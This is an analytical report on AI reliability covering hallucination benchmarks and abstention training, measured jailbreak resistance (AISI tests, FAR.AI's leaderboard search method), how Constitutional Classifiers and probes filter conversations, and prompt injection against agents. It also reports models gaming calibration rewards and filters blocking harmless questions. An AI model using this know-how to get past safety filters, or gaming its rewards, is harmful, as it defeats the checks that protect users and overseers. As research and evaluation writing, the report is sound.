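Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular evaluations to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". These include the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

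The audit shows what tests reward, which is not necessarily what developers train for. Companies choose their own training rewards and can penalise wrong answers even if public leaderboards don't. This includes OpenAI, where most of the paper's authors worked, so public benchmarks aren't solely to blame. Most of the ten tests measure reasoning, coding or following instructions. A habit of guessing on these might carry over to questions about obscure people, but the audit can't show that it does.

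Other evidence makes the link more plausible. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but afterwards it matched less well. That change can't be traced to benchmark scoring in particular. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests another possible cause, that people rating answers for training often prefer confident ones. It also argues that some false answers would occur anyway and that rewards for guessing add to them. The rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues studied had a similar bias, since they mostly rewarded answers for including things.

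### Training models to abstain

If the incentive is the problem, changing the reward should change the behaviour. Early attempts used one fixed penalty, such as TruthRL's one-point deduction for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. Training one model to follow whatever threshold the user asks for was harder. Wu and colleagues tried this with the t/(1 − t) penalty, but their model abstained about equally often at every threshold.

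He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced much of this failure to the formula that DeepSeek also used, which divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. Suppose a model writes 16 replies to a question, half of them wrong and half "I don't know". At a threshold of 0.5, the wrong answers earn −1 and their advantage is −1. At 0.9, they earn −9, but the standard deviation is nine times larger, so their advantage is still −1. Only groups that also include right answers preserve some of the difference between the two penalties, and such groups were rare.

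He and colleagues left out the division, so the advantages became −0.5 and −4.5. Questions with high thresholds then dominated training and could make it unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for those questions. They multiplied the gains and penalties by the same factor to keep the right choice between answering and abstaining the same.

They trained a model with 4 billion weights on 30,000 questions, half in mathematics and half factual, then tested it on eight benchmarks. When the user raised the threshold from 10% to 90%, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, and it abstained on 49% of questions instead of 19%. If those averages applied to a single set of 100 questions, the results would be:

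| Requested confidence | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 26 | 19 |
| 90% | 41 | 10 | 49 |

The user avoids 16 wrong answers but loses 14 right ones. That is worthwhile when a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not for casual questions. The model also fell well short of the 90% accuracy the user asked for. But it did not lose much ability. When it had to answer every question, it averaged 46.6% accuracy, compared with 47.1% for a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

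The method helped less with obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, a larger model with 30 billion weights fell an average of 36.8 percentage points short of the requested accuracy, hardly better than the 37.2 points after ordinary training. But its average score, which penalises wrong answers, improved from −0.309 to −0.132. The model withheld many more false answers, but those it still gave were rarely right. So the new reward made it answer less often without training it to pick out the few questions it could answer correctly.

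A badly designed reward can make a model too cautious or teach it to cheat. *CalibraRL* (2026) trains models that use a search program to answer questions. To discourage needless abstention, it adjusts the reward for "I don't know" according to how well the model can answer the question when it tries. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), models had to state their confidence, and an abstention counted as a wrong answer. Some learned to abstain because certain formulas rewarded a wrong answer with low confidence more than an attempt to answer correctly.

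Commercial developers also have to consider how many unanswered questions users will accept. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, said on an IBM podcast that a model that says "I don't know" to everything isn't very useful. A company that trains its chatbot to abstain on half of all questions might reduce hallucinations but lose customers to a competitor whose chatbot guesses.

### Has the scoring changed?

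Some newer tests penalize falsehoods. AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis introduced in late 2025, subtracts points for wrong answers to factual questions. The legal benchmark in reports on GPT-6.2 Astra gives zero to a whole submission if it contains an invented citation, so leaving out a doubtful citation is usually safer than making one up. Both move toward the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend, but neither changes the scoring of the ten evaluations in their audit.

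The best-known results of 2026, including those for ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, were still plain success rates. In October 2026, He and colleagues tested their models on GPQA and MMLU-Pro using their own score, which accounted for abstention. Their work shows that researchers can add penalties to old tests without writing new questions, but not that the developers at the top of the leaderboards have started to train for those penalties.

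### Evidence that would count against this view

Supporters of the effort explanation can account for any failure, since they can always say that developers should have put in more effort. To make the explanation testable, someone has to decide, before seeing the results, what counts as effort to close the gap and predict how much progress a given increase should bring.

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, analysed 198 research papers and found that robot models improve with more data, larger size and more computation. Image classifiers also become more robust with more computation, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human level that way would cost far more than any developer could spend. When progress costs that much, saying that a problem got too little effort amounts to saying that it is hard.

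A fair test for robot hands would track errors on the same handling tasks while developers greatly increased their spending on those tasks. If developers collected ten times as much varied movement data and trained much larger models on it, but the error half-life did not shorten, lack of effort would be a poor explanation for the slow progress. A rise in total robotics funding would not be enough, because the money might go to drones.

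A developer could test the incentive argument for hallucination by training two versions of a leading model that differ only in the penalty for wrong answers. If both gave equally many false answers about obscure subjects, the argument would fail. If the penalty reduced false answers but the number of right ones stayed the same, incentives would explain the guessing, and missing or unrecalled knowledge would explain why the model still couldn't answer those questions correctly.

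Researchers can compare jailbreaks within a single model because developers protect some topics much more heavily than others. If skilled attackers needed no more time to get help with biological weapons than with a barely protected topic, the extra effort would have achieved nothing.

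## Does targeted effort make models harder to jailbreak?

Skilled attackers need much longer to jailbreak a model on the topics its developer protects most heavily. The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023. Its staff pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes by using a weakness that was already public. Doing the same on the later system took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak.

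The expert still succeeded both times. In a report covering models released up to October 2025, AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information roughly as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

If an attacker makes attempts at a steady rate, taking 40 times as long means each attempt is about 40 times less likely to succeed. The chance of success would then have halved about every five weeks over the six months, a shorter half-life than in any of the fast cases. But two tests don't establish a trend, and AISI does not name the systems, which may come from different companies. Search time is also a poor measure of the difficulty for later users, who only need a copy of the jailbreak.

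### Differences by topic, company and access

Xander Davies, whose team at AISI runs these tests, gave further comparisons in a talk that the research non-profit FAR.AI published. The times from Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, and from the AISI report are:

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
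| One model, by type of harm | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", since it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. The comparison within one model is the most useful for judging the effect of targeted effort, because the model's general abilities are the same in both tests. One attack took about 30 times longer than the other, whereas the two times should have been similar if the extra protection had achieved nothing.

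Effort may not explain the whole difference. AISI says a topic with few legitimate uses is easier to defend, because a strict filter inconveniences fewer honest users. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, while programmers ask about security flaws every day. Protection also varies within a topic, and AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

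General improvements in models seem to help much less. AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people attacked AI agents. AISI then compared how well each model resisted the attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions. The GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies describes the trend as positive but small beside the 40-fold difference between the two systems. He credits that difference to companies' investment in filters and safety training. As with image classifiers, making models more capable did not also make them robust. A more capable model can become easier to attack if its developer doesn't also upgrade the filters around it.

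AISI saw much less progress on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off the filters, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies it no longer controls. Experts broke these models much faster than the best-protected closed models, but about as fast as they broke closed models from companies with weaker safeguards. In some early work, researchers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, but AISI considers it unclear how well this can work in practice.

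### How Constitutional Classifiers work

AISI attributes the progress on biological misuse to safety training, faster repair of known jailbreaks, and extra monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These are smaller models that read a conversation and estimate whether it is harmful. Anthropic built the original version in four steps:

1. Staff wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow.
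2. A language model used the list to write many examples of harmful and harmless requests and answers, and varied their wording and style.
3. Anthropic trained classifiers on these examples to tell harmful content from harmless content.
4. In use, one classifier checked the user's message and another checked the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

The harmless examples matter because a filter trained only on dangerous ones might block every question about chemistry. Because the examples come from written rules, Anthropic can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new training data.

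Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to expose its weaknesses. Anthropic then tested an improved version of its classifiers on jailbreaks left out of their training, including some designed to beat classifiers. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and they added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. AISI worked with Anthropic on the classifiers, and Davies says his team found attacks, reported them and helped fix them.

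The successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) saves computation by reserving the expensive check for suspicious conversations. A linear probe first examines every exchange. The probe takes numbers that the model has already computed while writing its answer, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up, which costs almost nothing. If the total passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

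final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Each score is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. Suppose the probe gives a score of 2, equivalent to an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier gives −1, or 27%. The final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, or about 66%. The probe's high score, based on the model's internal state, outweighs the classifier's lower score, based on the text, so an attacker gains less by disguising the text alone.

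This system needs only 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers, while a version that ran a full classifier on every exchange needed 150% as much. If the previous generation added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, as reported in 2025, this one adds less than 1%. It refuses 0.05% of real queries. Testers also found high-risk weaknesses about 43% less often than in the version with the full classifier, but they found so few that one more or one fewer could change the comparison.

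These are Anthropic's own measurements, and the refusal figures from 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable because one counts conversations and the other counts queries. But the filters' computing cost has fallen so far that it is no longer a good reason for a major developer to go without them. How much the filters inconvenience honest users depends on how strictly the developer sets them, as Anthropic's next major release showed.

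### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave to a small group of cybersecurity partners. In the month before the release, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter triggered, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

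Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use, with safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claims at launch that the model's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak.

Three days later, the US government restricted access. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

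Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, all already known. The statement adds that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its cyber abilities.

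Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access the next day.

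The government has said much less about the bypass. In a letter seen by Bloomberg, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks associated with the models". NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a post in which he said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Lutnick did not explain in either statement how serious officials thought the bypass was. The claim that it was minor comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in restoring access. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

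The hours needed to find a jailbreak could not have settled this disagreement, because they don't measure how much harm it makes possible. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to make use of it
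- how easily someone can obtain it

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first.

### What strict filters cost honest users

Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them should reach only harmless or borderline material. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, and Anthropic says the Amazon technique reached only material within it.

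Users quickly noticed that the safeguards also caught harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the day after launch, asking "What is protein?" was enough to send a user to the weaker model, though Fable 5 answered the question normally soon afterwards. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% in August but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

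A reduction that large suggests that most of the blocked biology requests were harmless, or that Anthropic decided to accept more risk. Either way, the company could make its filters stricter whenever it wanted, but user complaints limited how strict it kept them. A developer whose customers are mostly programmers would face the same pressure over cybersecurity.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

AISI does not name most of the systems in its comparisons, and Anthropic's figures describe its own products. FAR.AI therefore ran the same attacks on leading models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests, which were run in June and July 2026 on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half the goals were technical requests that experts had reviewed, and half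 were simpler requests with an obvious harmful purpose.

The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources, which could form more than 100 million combinations. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. Each had to pass three rounds for a given model and area:

1. It had to work on at least half of 8 goals.
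2. It had to work on at least half of 24 new goals.
3. It had to work on at least 75% of all 72 goals, or 54 of them, to count as universal.

The first two rounds cheaply removed weak candidates, so the team could save the full test for those with a realistic chance. The final results were:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
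|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The table includes a jailbreak if it was universal in at least one of the five areas. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the combinations the expert chose worked, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The $58 figure therefore overstates the difficulty for an experienced attacker who has these tools and understates it for someone who would have to build them first.

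The average cost is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so it falls when many of them are small variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues also calculated a stricter cost that discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of about 100 further tries to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable. On that measure, finding a jailbreak in the four areas other than biology costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prices depend heavily on the method, but the order of the models stays the same.

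### Why $14,000 is a lower bound

The team found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not divide by the number of successes and used the rule of three instead. Under this rule, if 1,000 random combinations contain no success, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would succeed. An attacker who tried combinations in random order would then expect to test at least 333 before finding one that worked. Multiplying the minimum number of combinations by the cost of testing each gives about $14,200.

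The true cost could be far higher, and if no combination in the pool works, no amount of spending on this method would be enough. The figure also depends mainly on the size of the search. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for Grok 4.5 in biology, where they also found nothing. A larger search that found nothing would have produced a higher figure for the same models.

The bound applies only to attackers who use this method. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses because running them on every model and goal would have cost too much. They expect such attacks to work best against the strongest safeguards. An expert with a better method might spend less than $14,000, and a well-funded group could easily afford even the full amount.

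### Biological misuse on the leaderboard

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological misuse on any of the four models, including the two weakest. This fits AISI's finding that developers protect biology most heavily. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal in biology for Grok 4.3, but none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. This suggests work aimed at biology in particular, because a general improvement should have helped in the other areas too.

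However, the scoring may have missed some successful jailbreaks. Three automated judges had to agree that an answer was harmful, complete enough and relevant. When people checked a sample of answers, they found the judges had missed 20 of 60 successful biological jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judges probably miss fewer of the most detailed answers, since the 10 combinations for Grok 4.3 passed the threshold. Still, the lack of biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weak evidence that their safeguards work well.

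The results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are more convincing. Human reviewers also checked 100 attempted jailbreaks on each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successes that the judges had missed. But FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, before Anthropic loosened its biology filters, so the biology result reflects stricter safeguards than users have had since August.

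### Prompt injection

A person who jailbreaks a chatbot wants its help to cause harm. In a prompt injection, the attacker targets someone else's AI agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. An agent that follows them might send the user's private documents to a stranger. A filter trained to recognise questions about weapons is little help here, because the user has done nothing wrong and the hidden instruction may look like an ordinary office task.

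An attacker can also plant many versions of an instruction and needs only one to work. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 40% of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent, though, because a developer may block a whole family of similar instructions at once, or one overlooked weakness may let them all through. Testers therefore can't predict from a single-attempt success rate how an agent will cope with a persistent attacker, and need to measure repeated attempts directly.

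The leaderboard provides no evidence on this problem, because FAR.AI sent messages directly to the models and did not run them as agents. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers include prompt injection in their own tests. AISI's work with Gray Swan is more relevant because it involved attacks on agents. It found only a weak link between a model's ability and its resistance to attack, which suggests that developers can't count on more capable models to protect agents either.

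### Is weak security a choice?

In its launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI argues that developers with weak safeguards could fix them: "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology". Every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and other companies already run defences against all of them. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July.

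Davies, by contrast, thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it". Each time they improved their safeguards, his team built more sophisticated attacks. He expects this to continue wherever attackers are determined.

The two claims concern different attackers. FAR.AI tested a fixed set of mostly public techniques, and two companies' models resisted all of them. Davies means experts who invent a new attack when the old ones stop working. A developer's model could meet FAR.AI's standard, and AISI's team could still jailbreak it within a day. Both organisations agree that investment explains most of the difference between companies, and AISI's finding that ability and resistance are only weakly correlated supports this view.

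FAR.AI's comparison alone can't prove the point, because the four companies differ in more than their safeguards. A direct test would add the public defences to a vulnerable model such as Grok 4.5 and repeat the same attacks. The word "choice" also understates the difficulty, since Anthropic had to move staff from other work and its customers could no longer get answers to some harmless questions. But the best-known defence now needs little computing power, its design is public, and the models that resisted are successful commercial products. FAR.AI's claim is convincing for the kinds of attack it used.

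Davies's view is harder to judge because his talk predates Fable 5. The time to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two systems, whereas it would have stayed about the same if attackers had fully made up for each new defence. For Fable 5, Anthropic reported thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, although those hours came from many testers with different skills. Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak as of 30 June 2026, but it also says that making a model completely robust is probably impossible and that it expects people to find more jailbreaks.

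Attackers have adapted, but the best-protected companies' models have recently become harder to jailbreak. That weakens the claim that an adapting attacker must keep the gap as wide as before. It doesn't show that the gap can close completely, since one reusable jailbreak would undo much of the progress until the developer found and blocked it.

Better safeguards at two companies also do little to stop an attacker who can switch to another model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much easier to jailbreak for help with chemical weapons, explosives or hacking. Open-weight models need no jailbreak once someone trains away their refusals, and AISI estimates that they are four to eight months behind the best closed models. Strong safeguards on the leading models can therefore delay wide access to a dangerous ability by some months, a delay that AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". Governments and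 companies could use that time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws before more attackers can find them.

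## Do models invent facts because they lack knowledge or because they guess?

When a chatbot gives a false answer about an obscure person, it has failed to produce the right answer and has also guessed instead of saying "I don't know". More training text or better recall would help with the first problem. A different training reward could fix the second even if the model learned nothing new. A test that counts only right answers can't separate the two problems, because it scores a false answer the same as "I don't know".

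### Recall without search

SimpleQA, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each with one answer that should not change over time. Its writers aimed for questions that OpenAI's models of the time got wrong. Without search, o1-preview scored highest in OpenAI's first results, with 42.7% right. GPT-4o got 38.2% right, declined only about 1% and got the rest wrong.

Google DeepMind found errors in the test's answer key, too many questions on some topics, and questions that repeated each other, so it built a corrected version with 1,000 questions, SimpleQA Verified. On that version, Google DeepMind (2025) reports scores of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The error rate fell from 45.5% to 27.9% in the roughly eight months between the two models' first releases, which gives a half-life of about 11 months. That is three times as long as for the ARC-AGI-2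 puzzles, but much shorter than for image classifiers, which took years to halve their error rate.

The gap between the same two models was similar on FACTS Parametric, another of Google's recall tests, where the newer model made 35% fewer errors. Both comparisons are of Google's models on Google's own tests, and neither shows what the models did when they couldn't answer a question.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

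An older OpenAI test, PersonQA, shows why that matters. It asks about public facts concerning particular people. In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, compared them with the older o1:

| PersonQA | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

News reports focused on the middle column, where the newer models did two and three times worse than the older one. But o3 also had the most right answers. It attempted 29 more questions out of every 100 than o1 did, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Since o3 had more knowledge than o1, its problem was guessing.

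The smaller o4-mini had both problems, giving fewer right answers than o1 while attempting many more questions. OpenAI noted that smaller models have less knowledge of the world and tend to hallucinate more.

### Three measures from one set of answers

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the test from Artificial Analysis that subtracts points for wrong answers, separates knowledge from guessing more systematically. An AI agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. The agent also removed or rewrote ambiguous questions, and the team tried the remaining questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough.

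The models have no search tool and are instructed to answer only when confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. A second model grades "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain, the grader records the question as not attempted.

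Three measures come from these grades:

- Accuracy, a, is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The conditional hallucination rate, h, is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, instead of abstaining or answering in part.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

Any two of these determine the third. A model fails to answer a share 1 − a of the questions correctly, and it answers a fraction h of those wrongly. Wrong answers therefore make up h(1 − a) of the whole test, and

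net score = a − h(1 − a)

with the result multiplied by 100. At launch, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a conditional rate of 81%, which gives 0.39 − 0.81 × 0.61 = −0.10, or a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus knew slightly less, with an accuracy of 36%, but had a conditional rate of 48%. Its net score was 4.8, the highest of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

If h were zero, the net score would equal a, so knowledge sets the highest score a model can reach, and guessing determines how far it falls below that. Claude 4.1 Opus lost about 31 points to wrong answers, and GPT-5 lost about 49.

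The scoring has a loophole, because a model that always abstains gets a conditional rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have ranked fourth at launch. No real model came close to always abstaining, and even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. But the fourth-place ranking also shows how poor the first results were. Artificial Analysis noted in its launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

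### From 4.8 to 54 in a year

Gemini 3 Pro broke the record within days by scoring 13 (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*), mainly because it knew more. Its accuracy was 54% and its conditional rate was 88%, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, so it guessed almost every time it didn't know the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 33 in early 2026.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised the questions. It removed those that too many models could answer, along with the 600 it had published, then added new ones and corrected others. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

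The identity fills in figures that the published results leave out:

| Per 100 questions | Version | Right | Wrong | Neither | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54 | 41 | 5 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 36 | 54 |

Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. But most models score lower on the new questions, so easier questions can't explain the rise from 33 to 54.

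The two older Gemini models are the best comparison because they were tested on the same version of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page lists their accuracy as 56% and 55%, so Gemini 3.1 Pro had no more knowledge than its predecessor. (Early reports gave Gemini 3 Pro 54%.) Its net score was 20 points higher because it gave about half as many wrong answers. The releases were three months apart, which implies a half-life for wrong answers of a little over three months.

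Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts this result if a developer stops rewarding guesses. The comparison shows that a developer can remove many false answers without adding any knowledge, though it is not a controlled experiment, because Google probably changed more than one thing between the releases.

### Fable 5.1 and Carbon

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version, 68%. With a net score of 46, its conditional rate must be about 69%. Carbon has a published rate of 11%, and solving the identity for a gives

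a = (net score + h) / (1 + h) = (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11 = 0.59

Carbon therefore answers about nine fewer questions correctly out of every 100 than Fable 5.1 but scores eight points higher. Fable 5.1 gives nearly five times as many wrong answers as Carbon.

Carbon hasn't necessarily stored fewer facts, because a model that declines 36 questions has probably declined some it would have got right. He and colleagues found this loss of correct answers when they trained models to abstain. Accuracy on this test therefore depends on both how much a model has stored and how readily it answers.

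Which model is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22k and Carbon scores about 58.6 − 4.6k, so they tie when k is about 0.54. Carbon is therefore better for anyone who loses more from a false answer than about half of what they gain from a right one. With a penalty of 9 points, which suits someone who wants 90% confidence, Carbon still scores about 17 and Fable 5.1 scores −130. Someone looking for ideas to check later might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1.

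### What a 4% hallucination rate means

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest conditional rate on the new version, 4%, but it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly. Its net score isn't among the three highest, so it can't be above 46. Its accuracy is therefore at most (0.46 + 0.04) / 1.04, or about 48%. Out of 100 questions, Argon gets no more than 48 right and about 2 wrong, and it declines or only partly answers at least 50.

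Training that rewards models for declining to answer would produce this pattern of few errors and many unanswered questions. Other methods could too, such as a separate check that withholds doubtful answers, and it is impossible to tell from the scores which method was used.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. On the first version of the test, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion weights. A model that small can store only a tiny fraction of the facts that Argon can.

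The conditional rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 68 out of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and declines 10. Its rate is 22/32, or 69%. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it used to decline, and makes no new mistakes, its rate rises to 22/31, or 71%.

This affects the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 − h a weight of 5%. In the example, the new fact adds 0.10 points to the index through accuracy and removes 0.11 through the conditional rate, so the model's index score falls slightly even though it knows more. The net score, by contrast, rises from 46 to 47. Still, the index now penalises wrong answers to factual questions, which gives developers who want a high ranking a reason to reduce guessing.

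### Why models guess about things they half know

Models guess more often about some things they don't know than about others. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of question about art and research. One kind asked about real but obscure items, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The other used the same wording but asked about made-up artworks and papers.

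The models tended to give false answers about the real items and to abstain on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title doesn't appear in the training text, so a model can detect that it has no information about it. An obscure real item appears a few times, perhaps enough for the model to recognise the name but not to supply the details, so a guess has some chance of being right.

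If this explanation is correct, missing knowledge and guessing overlap as causes, because models guess most where their knowledge is partial. The experiment was small, with 50 questions of each kind in each field, and it did not measure how often the items appeared in any model's training text. It does show that models can sometimes detect when they lack knowledge, an ability that training could build on.

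GPT-5.2 abstained much more often when it reasoned before answering, especially on questions about obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often when they reasoned first.

### How much search helps

Models with web search can answer nearly all short questions like those in SimpleQA. Fan and colleagues cite scores of 90% for a version of GPT-4o with search and 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so a perfect model would score around 97%.

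Everyday products have not done quite as well. The AI company Oumi checked Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that they were accurate on 85% of 4,326 searches in October 2025 and on 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. SimpleQA also has 4,326 questions, so Oumi probably used them as its searches. If so, the errors concern obscure facts and are weaker evidence about ordinary searches.

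The error rate fell from 15% to 9% in four months, a half-life of five to six months. A 9% error rate still means 90,000 false answers in every million of that kind. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Deep View that this scale worried him more than the accuracy rate.

### A real source that doesn't support the claim

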